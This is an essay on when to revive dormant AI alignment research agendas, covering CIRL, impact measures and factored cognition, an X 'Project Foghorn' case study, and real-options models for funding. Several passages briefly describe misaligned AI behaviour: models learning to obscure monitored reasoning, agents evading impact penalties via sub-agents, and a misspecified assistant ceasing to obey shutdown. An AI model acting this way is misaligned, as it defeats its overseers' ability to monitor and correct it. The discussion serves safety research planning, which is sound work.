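# When to reopen a dormant alignment research agenda, and how much of it to keep alive

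## What a dormant alignment agenda is and why returning to it can have value

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people who build and use them intend, and on keeping them that way as they become more capable. Much of the worry is about future systems powerful enough to cause great harm if their goals differ from what those people intend.

An alignment research agenda is a line of research with a stated goal, a method, and an argument for why success would make AI safer. It is dormant if few or no people now work on it but nobody has shown it to be unworkable. Models, tools and computing costs keep changing, so a good reason for stopping work five years ago may no longer apply.

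Arb Research, the group behind the annual survey *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), uses the word "agenda" more loosely. On its *Methodology* page, the group accepts similar methods, similar aims, or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators" as enough to make an agenda. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) had already called the agenda "an odd unit" because one agenda can span several teams and one researcher can belong to several agendas. The definition matters once people leave. An agenda defined as a group of collaborators ends when they scatter, but one defined as a goal, a method and an argument outlives the group, and someone else can pick it up, though perhaps with considerable effort.

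### Four states that look alike from outside

When nobody seems to be working on an idea, there are four quite different things that might be true of it.

Someone may have refuted the agenda by showing that its method cannot reach the goal or that reaching the goal would not make AI safer. Full refutations seem to be rare, because an objection usually applies to one version of a proposal but not to similar ones. For example, one AI governance proposal is to regulate every training run that uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Critics answer that algorithms improve so fast that no fixed threshold keeps tracking danger. If they are right, a fixed threshold won't work, but their objection doesn't rule out a threshold that regulators lower every year.

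The idea may be dormant. Here no result stands against it, and people simply stopped.

A dormant agenda may have been absorbed, meaning that its central idea lives on in current practice under another name or for another reason. The 2023 survey listed an Anthropic agenda called "externalised reasoning oversight", which involved training a language model to reason aloud in readable text and using that text to supervise it. The 2024 edition put the agenda among those without public outputs that year, so a reader could reasonably have considered it dormant. The 2025 edition lists 17 papers and posts under chain-of-thought monitoring, the supervision of a model's written reasoning. The older plan also included penalising models in training for reasoning that seemed dangerous, but according to the 2025 entry, this kind of optimisation pressure could teach a model to obscure what it writes.

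An agenda may also have gone dormant without anyone seriously trying it. Some proposals consist of a single blog post. The lack of results is then almost no evidence about whether the idea works, because testing it would have taken months of work that nobody did.

Mixing these up wastes money and time. A funder who thinks a dormant agenda was refuted will never look at it again. If they mistake an absorbed agenda for a dormant one, they may pay a new team to rebuild something that much of the industry already uses. Mistaking an untried idea for a dormant agenda will probably waste only a few days, spent looking for why work stopped when it had never started.

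### Which ideas researchers count as abandoned

In an online discussion among alignment researchers, one participant asked which ideas the field had more or less abandoned and suggested six. Another added a seventh, HCH.

- Impact measures: penalise an AI system for side effects, so that it finishes its task while changing little else.
- Quantilizers: have the system pick at random from the better end of a range of ordinary, trusted actions, and so avoid the extreme choices that a search for the single best action can turn up.
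- Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL): treat person and machine as partners in a game that both score by the person's preferences, which only the person knows, so that the machine has reason to watch and ask.
- Microscope AI: train a powerful model, never let it act, and study its internals to extract what it has learned for people to use.
- STEM AI: train a system on science, engineering and mathematics alone, so that it lacks the knowledge of people it would need to manipulate them.
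- Market making: train one model to predict what a person will conclude about a question, and a second model to supply the arguments that shift the prediction most, until no further argument moves it.
- HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH": picture a person who answers a hard question with the help of copies of themselves, each of whom can consult further copies, and train an AI system to approximate the whole arrangement.

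Someone immediately asked whether the questioner meant that the ideas on the list were "correctly abandoned" or just that researchers seemed to have abandoned them. The questioner meant the second, so the list is a claim about where people spend their time, which anyone can check roughly by counting papers and people. Showing that the field was right to leave would take a separate argument about each idea, and nobody in the exchange offered a refutation of any of the seven.

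Several people disputed even the weaker claim. Two of them defended microscope AI. One predicted that most people will turn to something like it when the next training run looks "legitimately dangerous" and nobody knows how to control the result. This commenter thought Anthropic was especially likely to do so because Chris Olah, whom the commenter credits with the idea, works there. This is a forecast, and the commenter seemed a little surprised by their own confidence in it, but it gives a condition under which the idea would come back. The other defender denied that the field had dropped microscope AI, and pointed to language models that write code and machine-checkable proofs as evidence that people want what models know in a readable, symbolic form. This argument is weak because a model that writes a proof is producing ordinary output, whereas microscope AI requires people to extract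 knowledge from the model's internals.

The same commenter was fairly hopeful that variations on STEM AI could provide strong narrow abilities without a system that understands its strategic position, but expected these variations to stop working sooner than microscope AI would.

The disagreement over market making was different. The questioner had admitted that it was "only one post", which would make it an idea nobody has seriously tried. A defender replied that researchers had no more abandoned it than they had abandoned debate or amplification, two better-known methods of scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot check unaided). In this view, the whole family is currently hard to get working, and market making is on hold with the rest. Both descriptions could be accurate.

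Participants nearly agreed about CIRL. One researcher called it "basically the right idea", said that it is hard to make robust when the designer's assumptions are wrong, and granted that the field has largely abandoned it. That description fits a dormant agenda well. By contrast, one participant argued that quantilizers are still in use, though only by accident, as part of a penalty that developers add to training for unrelated reasons.

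HCH may also become relevant again. It rests on factored cognition, the hypothesis that people can split a hard question into small ones, each answerable by someone who does not see the whole. After OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through problems in long chains of written steps, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* discussed it under the heading "The revenge of factored cognition?" The question mark is warranted because a single model that reasons in steps sees the whole problem throughout, while the safety case for factored cognition depended on many small questions that a person could check separately.

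The 2025 survey differs from the discussion on which agendas are dormant. It has a live entry for mild optimisation, the family that includes quantilizers, with four outputs in the year to the end of November 2025. It also has one for assistance games, the later name for the CIRL framework, with five outputs. Microscope AI appears only as a cross-reference under a different agenda, and the other four ideas have no live entry. By comparison, a single technique in interpretability (the study of what a model computes internally) has 44 outputs.

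Whether two of the seven count as abandoned therefore depends on who classifies them, and the definition of dormancy allows for this by including agendas with "few" people as well as none. Four outputs a year is not much. The 2023 edition's guess was that the equivalent of about a thousand people worked full-time on the ordinary tuning of model outputs and the equivalent of two on mild optimisation, which is so few that the agenda can go dormant when one person takes another job.

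### Why the field loses track

The surveys began in 2023 because, according to the first one, the alignment field had "nearly no ratchet", meaning that little kept it from losing progress it had made. Researchers lacked common knowledge of what their colleagues were doing, what they had abandoned and why, and which ideas they had only renamed. Most existing maps of the field were too old to help. One of the survey's compilers had entered the field five years earlier and found that the live agendas had changed completely since.

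Renaming alone can make an active agenda look abandoned. An agenda on the human brain's social instincts, and how to give an AI system something like them, appeared as "Social-instinct AGI" in 2023, with an estimated one person working on it. The 2024 edition at first left it out, but the editors restored the entry after its researcher commented that he was still working on it. By 2025 it had become "Brainlike-AGI Safety", with six outputs. Anyone who searched each edition for the original name would have concluded that the work had stopped. When people really have left an agenda, there may be nobody to correct an omission like the one in 2024.

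Surveys of the field also change from year to year. For its 2025 survey, Arb Research split and merged many agendas, replaced the top-level division of the field, and described the resulting scheme as specific to that year. The survey grew from about 200 links in 2023 to about 800, and its compilers spent only about two hours on each entry. These choices are sensible for a guide to current work, but they make it hard to follow one idea across editions.

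The survey records less about inactive work. In the 2025 introduction, the team promises to track "things which didn't pan out". According to the *Methodology* page, agendas with no public output that year go to the bottom, and those known to be inactive go to a section titled "Graveyard". For most of these, the team asked people from the agenda whether it had missed anything, which is a real check on whether work continues. But the procedure doesn't include asking why work stopped or what would have to change for it to resume, so refuted and dormant agendas can end up under the same heading. The survey also relies only on public information, so private work inside a company can look dormant.

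The 2024 Graveyard is a limited guide to which agendas have stopped, because four of its five entries name groups of people: the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, the agent foundations team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the older generation of OpenAI staff, and David Krueger's laboratory at Cambridge. Only the fifth, a research group's work on interactions between language models, is a line of research that stopped. The list gives no reason for any entry. Krueger's laboratory appears elsewhere in the same edition as active at Mila, a research institute in Montreal. Agent foundations, the attempt to put concepts such as agency and optimisation on a mathematical footing, continued after the MIRI team closed and has ten outputs in the 2025 edition.

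### Option value

Dormant agendas matter because researchers may later have reason to return to them. This gives them option value, which is the value of being able to resume an agenda once more is known, without being committed to doing so.

Suppose a woman moves to a city with good trains and sells her car. Her driving licence is due for renewal, and the fee is small. She may never drive again, but if she takes a job in the country four years from now, a valid licence would let her start driving that week instead of going through lessons, a test and a waiting list. Renewing it keeps that option open without committing her to drive.

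Renewing the licence would be worthless if she knew she would never drive. It would also be a waste of money if she could get a new one in an afternoon, because she would have the same choice without renewing. Research agendas also differ in how easily they can be restarted. A proposal that one clear paper sets out in full, and that a competent newcomer could restart in a week, needs no upkeep. An agenda that depends on specialised code and on the judgement of three people who have worked together for years is more like a licence that is hard to replace, so maintaining it can be worthwhile.

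Microscope AI is an intermediate case. If the forecast about dangerous training runs is right, developers will want it at short notice and under pressure, and building the tools from nothing would take far too long. But much of the tool-building continues anyway, because interpretability is popular for other reasons. The work specific to the agenda, getting useful knowledge out of a model that nobody runs as an agent, could lapse.

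Almost every unrefuted idea has some option value, so option value alone is not enough to decide whether to spend money on an agenda. A researcher, team lead or funder has to make six decisions in order, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. For example, nobody can say which change should bring people back to an agenda without knowing why they stopped working on it.

1. Record why the work stopped, and above all the binding constraint, the one obstacle whose removal would change the verdict.
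2. Estimate what the option to return is worth, given how likely that obstacle is to go and how much the agenda could then achieve.
3. Set reopening triggers: observable changes, named in advance, that call for someone to test the agenda again. They may concern models, tools, the price of computation, or the threat that the agenda aims to prevent.
4. Decide whether to maintain the agenda. After work stops, people leave, code breaks and unwritten know-how disappears, and a small continuing effort can slow that loss.
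5. Allocate money and people between agendas that are out of favour and the current favourites, which compete for the same budget.
6. Re-test when a trigger fires, with a small, time-limited experiment or proof attempt that checks whether the binding constraint has really gone, before anyone commits a team to the agenda.

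## Recording why the work stopped

Suppose a team drops an agenda and records only "didn't work" in a planning document. Two years later, a much stronger language model comes out. If the team stopped because the old model couldn't follow the method's instructions, someone should try again, and it might take only a week. If the team stopped because a colleague found a hole in the argument that success would make AI safer, the new model doesn't fix that hole, and even a good result would be worthless. Someone reading "didn't work" can't tell which of these happened, so they can't write a trigger for reopening the agenda.

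Researchers have little incentive to record why they stopped working on an agenda. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) argues that alignment needs to reverse several habits of mainstream AI research, including weak rewards for negative results. In a pilot check of ten alignment papers, Navaie found complete reporting in one and a substantive discussion of limitations in nine. This is weak evidence, since one person did all the coding and the 95% interval for complete reporting runs from about 2% to 40%. But it does suggest that when nobody wrote a retrospective, the limitations section of an agenda's last paper may be the best record of why the work stopped.

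### What would reverse each kind of reason

| Why work stopped | What would reverse it | What would not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in the argument | A repaired argument, or a narrower claim that the flaw doesn't touch | Better models or cheaper computation |
| A failed experiment | A specific fault in the experiment, or a change in a condition that the result depended on | Renewed enthusiasm |
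| Models too weak | A model that has the particular ability the method needs | A higher score on a general benchmark |
| A missing tool | A working tool that people outside the team that built it can use | A demonstration on one chosen example |
| Cost | A fall in the price of the main input below a stated figure | A fall in the price of something else |
| An assumption about AI design that no longer held | A return to that design, or a restatement of the agenda for current systems | Further progress within the old design |
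| People or money leaving | A funder and a competent lead | A new technical result, unless it attracts them |
| Losing out to a rival | Evidence that the rival fails at something the agenda might do | Slow progress by the rival |

Weak models and high costs are the easiest reasons to recheck because someone can measure model capability and cost every year. A failed experiment is harder to recheck because the idea may be wrong or the models of the day may have been too weak for it, and one negative result often fits both explanations. The team should at least record which model it used and what the failure looked like, so that a later reader can judge which explanation is more likely.

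When researchers leave an agenda, people often give a technical reason afterwards. It helps to ask those who left whether they would have continued with two more years of funding. If they say yes, lack of money was probably the main reason they stopped.

Work can stop for several reasons at once. You can check a proposed binding constraint by imagining it gone and asking whether the work would now succeed. If it wouldn't, the record is missing at least one other reason.

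### Project Foghorn

One of the fullest public records of a stopped project comes from energy research. In the summer of 2013, someone at X, Google's laboratory for speculative technology, read a paper about turning seawater into liquid fuel by Matthew Eisaman, a scientist at the research company PARC. Kathy Hannun, whom some press reports call Kathy Cooper, volunteered to lead an investigation, and Eisaman took leave to join her. *Three things I learned from turning seawater into fuel* (Hannun, 2016) is her own account of the project.

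Seawater holds a lot of carbon, mostly as bicarbonate. *Quitting = optimism?* (Hohne, 2021), written for X's newsletter, describes how the team used electricity to make the water more acidic, which turned the bicarbonate into carbon dioxide gas that could be drawn off. A catalyst and heat would then combine the gas with hydrogen to make fuel. A separate plant would make the hydrogen from water using renewable electricity. Burning the fuel would release only carbon taken from the sea.

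The team agreed at the start to stop if it became unrealistic to produce fuel for $5 per gallon-equivalent (the amount with the energy of a gallon of gasoline) within five years. X calls this a "kill metric". As Hannun explains, fuel at $8 would have been competitive at the pump in the most expensive markets, such as Scandinavia. Distribution, marketing, profit and the like would take about $3 of that, leaving $5 for production.

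About half the work then went into estimating costs. A chemical engineer who had built cost models for oil refineries made sure the estimates included maintenance, labour, taxes and overhead, which a team of enthusiasts might have forgotten.

The chemistry worked, but the costs were too high. According to Greentech Media's *How Google Is Using Moonshots to Solve Climate Change*, the team first expected to make the fuel for $5 to $6 per gallon-equivalent, but after two years it looked closer to $15. Gasoline had meanwhile fallen to about $3. Hannun told The New York Times for *They Promised Us Jet Packs. They Promised the Bosses Profit* (2016) that she still thought the team could reach $5, but in "more like 15 to 20 years". X ended the project on her recommendation at a staff meeting in January 2016, and everyone on the team received a bonus. Foghorn stopped because it would take too long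 to bring the cost down, which is a good reason to look at it again later.

Hannun also says the project stopped because cheap fuel from seawater needed much more research into extracting carbon dioxide and making renewable hydrogen, and X was the wrong place for such specialised early-stage work. A different organisation with the same results might have carried on.

The team also published a paper, *Indirect ocean capture of atmospheric CO2* (Eisaman, Rivest and colleagues, 2018). For the cheapest arrangement, capture next to a desalination plant, it put the likely cost at $604 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided and the best case at $373. X dates publication of the team's research to 2016 on its web page *The Foghorn Collection*, but Hannun was still promising the technical results that December, and this paper came out in March 2018.

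Later accounts differ on what was missing. Hohne lists both carbon dioxide extraction and renewable hydrogen under "Cause of death". Astro Teller, the head of X, named only hydrogen in a statement about the end of Makani, Alphabet's wind-power company. According to the text in North American Clean Energy's *News from Alphabet re Makani Airborne Wind*, X could not move forward until someone worked out how to make large amounts of carbon-neutral hydrogen cheaply.

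Rough arithmetic suggests that the cost of hydrogen was only part of the problem. Burning a gallon of gasoline releases nearly 9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so making a gallon of substitute takes about that much as raw material. At $604 a tonne, the carbon dioxide costs a little over $5, which uses up the whole production budget even if the hydrogen is free. At the best-case $373, it costs a little over $3. (The comparison is loose because the paper's figures are for the cost of avoided emissions, which isn't quite the cost of gas delivered to a fuel plant.) Cheap hydrogen would have made Foghorn viable only if the cost of capture had also been near the bottom of its range.

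The team used the $5 rule to decide when to stop, but the rule isn't yet a reopening trigger because it doesn't specify what to watch afterwards. Teller's statement comes closer because it names something to watch, but it doesn't put a number on "cheaply".

The published results are enough to work out a trigger. A gallon-equivalent needs a bit more than a kilogram of hydrogen. With capture at its best-case cost, the hydrogen would have to cost less than about $1.50 a kilogram, and even less once the cost of the reactor is included. Peterson and Miller (2016), in *Hydrogen Production Cost from Solid Oxide Electrolysis*, a US Department of Energy record, projected about $2.80 to $5.80 a kilogram for a method that splits steam with electricity. The team had found this method the most promising, according to an unofficial copy of what seems to be X's own project page, *Foghorn*. A usable trigger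 might then be "carbon-neutral hydrogen below $1 a kilogram and capture below $350 a tonne", with a named person who checks both prices every January.

Even a good price trigger can miss a new technical process. In 2019 Eisaman was advising Prometheus, a company trying to make gasoline from carbon dioxide in the air. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The quest to make gasoline out of thin air* (2019), Foghorn had combined hot gases, while Prometheus used a different process that Eisaman saw as a possible step forward, though he was cautious about its chances. A trigger based on hydrogen prices would not have caught it.

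The seawater chemistry has also found another use. In 2021, Eisaman co-founded Ebb, a company that uses electricity to make seawater more alkaline so that it takes up more carbon dioxide. Canary Media's *Ebb Carbon wants to pull CO2 from the sky* traces the technology to his years of research. Ebb has since agreed to remove 3,500 tons of carbon dioxide for Google. Its announcement of the deal doesn't mention Foghorn, so a search for the project's name would miss it.

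X discussed Foghorn again in April 2026, in an episode of The Moonshot Podcast that also covers a project to harvest drinking water from air. The chapter list includes a segment on whether the water project could become a reality today, but no similar segment on Foghorn.

### Impact measures

Alignment agendas rarely have anything as convenient as a price per gallon, and their histories are harder to read.

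Work on impact measures began with the worry that a system will damage whatever its instructions leave out, like a robot that breaks a vase because the vase stands in its way. In 2018 Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind proposed penalising an agent for cutting off situations that it could have reached if it had done nothing. Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli then proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its own ability to pursue other goals. In simplified form, the agent's reward for taking action *a* in situation *s* becomes

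R(s, a) − λ × average over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary reward for the task, Qᵢ is how well the agent could then do at the i-th other goal, ∅ means doing nothing, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. Breaking the vase changes what the agent could achieve later, so the agent is penalized for it even if nobody mentioned vases.

One of the last prominent experiments succeeded. In 2020 Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tried the method in large, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live and die by simple rules. With a single random extra goal, the agent still did its task and avoided many side effects.

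People may have left for at least two reasons. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that an agent could get round impact penalties by building a second agent to do the work. This is a flaw in the argument, and fixing it would take a penalty that also covers what the second agent does. The other possible reason concerns an assumption about AI design. Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* that a system trained with rewards doesn't necessarily come to pursue reward. If he is right, a penalty inside the reward may shape the system's habits without giving it a lasting aim of keeping its impact low.

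Neither of these is a stated reason for stopping. If the researchers published one, it is hard to find, and the participant in the discussion described earlier who listed impact measures as abandoned gave none. The record should therefore list the binding constraint as "unknown", with both candidates beside it. Emailing three or four of the people involved would probably answer the question in an afternoon, but getting an answer will become harder as they forget.

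### Factored cognition

In 2016, Paul Christiano described HCH, a tree of people who consult copies of themselves. Ought, a non-profit research group, set out to use human participants to test the factored cognition hypothesis behind it.

Ought reported one such experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). The researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged one step of an argument without seeing the review or the other steps. The method caught some of the bad arguments, because a false claim tended to need an implausible step. But participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and Ought called the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. The group expected larger trees, more kinds of evidence and better instructions to help.

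That experiment was disappointing, but it came with a list of repairs and fell well short of a refutation. Ought then moved its effort from human participants to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models, which became a separate company in 2023. Before the split, Ought tested decomposition with models doing the small steps. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) reported that breaking up questions about scientific papers raised accuracy on three tasks, for example from 25% to 65% on describing the placebo in a clinical trial.

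Part of the original constraint may therefore be gone, since models can now do the small steps more cheaply than people and perhaps more consistently. But nobody in the placebo task was trying to mislead the system, and as a safety proposal HCH has to work even when someone is. It also faces the obfuscated-arguments problem, in which a false argument has so many steps that nobody can find the bad one. A record for factored cognition should list "small steps are unreliable" and "small steps can hide a deception" as separate problems, because better models help mainly with the first.

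### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

CIRL also has two plausible constraints, and here the choice between them decides whether the trigger has already fired.

One obstacle is computation. In the 2016 paper that introduced CIRL, Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell showed that solving the game reduces to a known type of problem, planning with hidden information. Here the person's goal is hidden, so the machine has to plan over everything it might come to believe about that goal. Later researchers found an exponentially faster method, in which the person acts partly to teach and the machine interprets each action as a hint. According to *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), this method is still too slow to use while a system is running.

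Progress on this constraint has been considerable. *AssistanceZero* (2025) reports that earlier experiments mostly used small grid worlds with around ten or fewer possible reward settings and unrealistic goals such as collecting lemons. Its own environment has about 10^400 possible settings. For an online version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that in the long run achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible result. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal, which most theorists believe is false. The paper's algorithms prescribe a policy for the person as well as for the assistant, and real people may not follow it.

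The other constraint is misspecification, meaning errors in the designer's assumptions about the person or about which goals are possible. The researcher who called CIRL "basically the right idea" named this as the difficulty. Ryan Carey had shown in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that such errors can remove the machine's reason to obey a shutdown instruction. The machine obeys because it takes the instruction as evidence about what the person wants. If its list of possible goals leaves out the true one, it can become confident in a wrong goal and treat the instruction as uninformative.

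If computation was the main obstacle, somebody should be re-testing CIRL now that faster planning algorithms exist. Those algorithms help much less if the obstacle was misspecification, because an assistant that plans perfectly from a wrong model of the person can still do the wrong thing. Misspecification seems the better diagnosis, since it bears directly on safety and faster planning does not remove it. But this is a judgement, because CIRL's originators do not seem to have published an account of why interest declined, and some people never stopped working on it.

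### A one-page record

The one-page form below has seven fields, filled in for CIRL as of October 2026. The threshold is a proposal that someone who knows the field should challenge, and meeting it would justify only a re-test.

| Field | Entry for CIRL |
| --- | --- |
| Claim | An assistant that is unsure what a person wants, and treats the person's behaviour as evidence about it, has reason to ask, defer and accept correction. |
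| Binding constraint | Misspecification: the reason to defer can vanish when the assistant's model of the person or its list of possible goals is wrong. Inferred from Carey's paper and one researcher's comment; no statement from the originators found. |
| Last measured value | No standard measurement of deference under misspecification found. On scale, the rival explanation: about 10^400 possible reward settings in *AssistanceZero*, against around ten or fewer in earlier work. |
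| Threshold | None found. Proposed: the assistant obeys at least 95 of 100 shutdown instructions when the person's true goal is missing from its list, in an environment that its designers did not choose. |
| Where code and data are | The *AssistanceZero* team released code and models. Save a copy and note whether it still runs. |
| Who knows it | Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell for the framework; the *AssistanceZero* team for the software; Carey for the objection. |
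| Review date | 1 April 2027, or sooner if anyone publishes a test of deference under misspecification. |

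## Estimating what the option to return is worth

Once the binding constraint is on record, a funder can roughly estimate the value of being able to return to the agenda. An invented two-stage example is enough to show how, and what the value depends on.

Doing the full work on the agenda costs 10 units of money, and the funder would pay up to 60 for success. With today's models the chance of success is 10%, so the expected net value of starting now is 0.1 × 60 − 10 = −4, and the funder shouldn't start now.

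However, there is a 30% chance that the binding constraint will be gone in two years, which would raise the chance of success to 40%. The work would then have an expected net value of 0.4 × 60 − 10 = 14. In the other 70% of cases, nothing has changed, so the funder leaves the agenda alone and loses nothing. Ignoring interest, the option to return is worth 0.3 × 14 = 4.2, even though starting today would lose money.

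If the know-how lapses in the meantime and restarting costs 18 instead of 10, the option is worth only 0.3 × (24 − 18) = 1.8. Maintenance that prevented the lapse would therefore be worth up to 4.2 − 1.8 = 2.4 over the two years.

You can also get 2.4 by multiplying the chance of the change (30%) by the extra cost of restarting (8). If the funder would restart the agenda with or without the lapse, maintenance only saves that extra 8, whether success is worth 60 or 600. So "this agenda could be hugely important" is a weaker argument for a large maintenance budget than it sounds. The argument is stronger if the lapse would make restarting impossible or not worth the cost, because maintenance then preserves the whole option.

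### How a deadline changes the value

If companies build and deploy very powerful AI systems before an alignment agenda produces results, those results may come too late to matter.

Suppose there is a 50% chance of this. Success is then worth 30 on average instead of 60, and the work after the change has an expected net value of 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2. The option is worth 0.6. After a lapse, the funder would have to pay 18 for an expected benefit of 12, so they wouldn't restart and the option would be worth nothing. Maintenance is therefore worth up to 0.6. The 50% risk removes about 86% of the option's value because it halves the benefit but leaves the cost unchanged.

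This calculation puts all the risk after the funder has paid for the work. If the risk all fell within the two years of waiting instead, the funder would see that it was too late and save the money. The three values would halve, to 2.1, 0.9 and 1.2. So with the same 50% risk, the option could be worth 0.6 or 2.1, depending on when the deadline is likely to fall.

In practice the deadline can arrive either during the wait or after work restarts. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that it arrives, and the work takes three years once it restarts. The chance of getting through the two years of waiting is 81%, and the chance of then finishing in time is about 73%. The option is worth 0.81 × 0.3 × (0.73 × 24 − 10), or about 1.8. At 20% a year it is worth about 0.4. The option is worth less for slow agendas, because each extra year of work is another year in which the deadline can arrive.

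A lapse can also do as much damage by delaying the work as by making it more expensive. If rebuilding the team costs nothing extra but takes long enough to raise the chance of being too late from the earlier 50% to 60%, the work is worth 9.6 and costs 10, so the funder wouldn't restart it.

### Why the levels for starting and stopping differ

In the example, the funder decides on a single date. Real conditions drift up and down, and a team may start, stop and start again. The economist Avinash Dixit worked out how to decide in this situation in his 1989 paper *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, using a model of a firm whose product's price moves at random.

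The firm pays a set-up cost *k* to start, a running cost *c* while it operates, and possibly an exit cost *l* to stop. If the price were sure to stay where it is, the firm should start when the price covers the running cost plus interest on the set-up cost, and stop when the price falls below the running cost minus interest on the exit cost.

When the price is uncertain, Dixit treats the idle firm and the active firm as two assets, each of which includes an option to turn into the other. An idle firm earns nothing, so all its value comes from the option to start. An active firm has its expected profits plus the option to stop. If *P* is the price, *r* the interest rate and μ the expected growth of the price, the two values are

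idle: V₀(P) = B × P^β

active: V₁(P) = P/(r − μ) − c/r + A × P^(−α)

The idle firm's option to start is worth more when the price is high, because starting is then more likely to be worthwhile. In the second line, P/(r − μ) − c/r is the value of operating forever, and the last term is the value of the option to stop, which is higher when the price is low. The exponents β and α depend on the interest rate, the price's growth rate and its volatility (how much it fluctuates).

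The firm should start at the price H where being active is worth *k* more than being idle, so V₁(H) − k = V₀(H). It should stop at the price L where V₀(L) − l = V₁(L). At each price, the two value curves must also have the same slope, or the firm could do better by switching slightly earlier or later. These conditions give four equations for the four unknowns A, B, H and L, which a computer can solve.

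H is higher than the simple rule suggests because, by starting, the firm gives up the chance to wait for more information. Pindyck (2005), in *Sunk Costs and Real Options in Antitrust*, gives the example of a factory that costs $10,000. It earns $1,000 in the first year and then either $1,500 or $500 every year forever, with equal chances. At 10% interest, building now has an expected profit of $1,000, while waiting a year and building only if earnings rise to $1,500 has an expected profit of $2,955. The simple rule is right if the firm has to decide now or never.

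L is lower than the simple rule suggests because a firm that stops has to pay the set-up cost again to restart if conditions improve. It is worth accepting some losses to avoid that cost.

When the price is between the two levels, an active firm should continue and an idle firm should stay idle. Starting requires better conditions than continuing does, an effect called hysteresis. Similarly, a team already working on an agenda can be right to continue even if another team with the same evidence would be wrong to take it up.

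Hysteresis is easily misused as an excuse for never stopping. The reason to continue at a loss is the future cost of restarting, regardless of money already spent. A team that could stop today and resume the work next year for almost nothing would have no reason to tolerate a loss now.

Dixit assumes that an unused investment "rusts" at once, so a firm that stops for even a day has to pay the full set-up cost again. In *Real Options*, Trigeorgis describes nearly the opposite case, an oil plant that can shut down when prices are low and reopen cheaply when they recover. Research teams are probably somewhere in between. Code may still run six months after people leave, and former members can still answer questions, but both get harder with time. Slower rust makes stopping less costly, which brings the two levels closer together. It also makes maintenance possible. Dixit's model leaves maintenance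 out because its firms are either fully active or completely idle.

### When discovery is uncertain

Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, extends Dixit's model to research, where a team can work for years and find nothing, unlike a factory, which starts producing when the firm opens it. A firm pays to set up a research unit, then pays running costs until it makes a discovery or gives up. The value of the patent changes randomly during the research. If the firm succeeds, it patents the discovery and immediately sells the patent at its current value.

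In Weeds's numerical example, the interest rate is 5% and the patent's value has a volatility of 20% a year and no trend. Discovery arrives at a rate of 0.5 a year while the firm is working, so it takes two years on average. She scales the costs so that a patent worth 1 exactly covers the running cost of finding it. The set-up cost is 0.5 on that scale, and stopping is free. She compares her results with the simple rule and with Dixit's model under equivalent assumptions.

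| | No uncertainty | Dixit's model | Weeds's research model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start above | 1.025 | 1.31 | 2.36 |
| Single level for both, if there is no set-up cost | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.54 |
| Stop below | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.06 |

In Dixit's model, the firm waits to start until the price is 31% above break-even, then keeps operating unless the price falls more than 20% below break-even. Without a set-up cost, it would start and stop at break-even, so the whole gap comes from that cost combined with uncertainty.

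The research firm waits much longer, until the patent is worth 2.36. But it gives up at 1.06, which seems odd because the research would still be profitable on average.

Suppose the patent is currently worth 1.03. If the firm makes the discovery this month, it sells the patent for 1.03 and can't make the same discovery again when the patent would sell for 2. If the firm stops now, it can come back when the market improves and make the discovery then. Weeds calls this the discovery effect. It raises the stopping level, while the set-up cost lowers it because the firm would have to pay that cost again to restart. With these numbers, the discovery effect is stronger.

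The title refers to the stopping level, which is above break-even instead of below it, though the starting level is still far higher. The result also depends on a fairly small set-up cost and fairly quick discovery. In Weeds's simulations, larger set-up costs bring the stopping level back below 1, and the results approach Dixit's as discovery becomes very slow.

For alignment, the discovery effect mostly disappears. Researchers who find a good method this year can publish it, and developers can use it in five years if they need it then. Finding it early doesn't fix its value at this year's level, and may leave more time for people to adopt it. There are exceptions, such as a striking demonstration of a danger, which may have most of its effect while it is new, so a team might sensibly delay it until regulators are paying attention. But in general a funder shouldn't use Weeds's model to justify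 closing an agenda that is still worth its cost. The starting level of 2.36 doesn't apply to alignment either, because the discovery effect raises it.

Dixit's gap carries over to alignment agendas, because it arises whenever the future is uncertain and restarting has a real cost. The figures 1.31 and 0.80 don't give its size here, though, because they depend on the volatility of a price, and an alignment agenda has no price.

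A deadline also makes the gap matter less. With less time for conditions to improve, there is less reason to require a margin above break-even before starting, or to bear losses to keep a team together. But break-even becomes harder to reach, because the results are less likely to arrive in time.

### No market price, and no proof of failure

Economists call an option to make a business investment a "real option", and they borrow much of the mathematics from financial markets. Trigeorgis describes the standard method, in which the analyst finds a "twin security", a traded asset whose price moves exactly in step with the value of the project. For an oil project, this might be shares in a similar oil company. The analyst can then calculate the option's value from market prices. Pindyck explains that valuing an undeveloped oil field this way doesn't require a forecast of the oil price.

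No share price tracks the prospects of impact measures or CIRL, so the funder has to guess the 30% and the 40% without a market to correct bad guesses.

More advanced formulas don't solve this. In another of Pindyck's examples, a factory costs $100 million to build. If its value has a volatility of 20% a year, the firm should wait until the factory would be worth $200 million. At 30%, the threshold rises to more than $270 million. Nobody has measured the volatility of an alignment agenda's prospects, so these formulas can't justify a precise starting level. The two-stage example is cruder, but a colleague can see and dispute every guess in it.

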